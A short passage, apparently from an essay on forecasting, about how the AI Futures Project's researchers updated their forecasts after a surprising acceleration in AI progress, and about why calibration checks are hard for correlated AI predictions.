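The rival's probability rises from 10% to slightly more than 50%. If the acceleration had been only 8% likely under the rival, that probability would have risen to just 18%. The AI Futures Project's researchers had reason to revise their forecasts a good deal, but they could not determine from the surprise alone which part of their model had failed. They list several possible explanations and reach no firm conclusion.

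A better test would be to collect a hundred of a forecaster's 4% predictions and check whether about four come true. This test is harder to apply to AI because one unexpectedly good generation of models could make 20 of those predictions come true at once.
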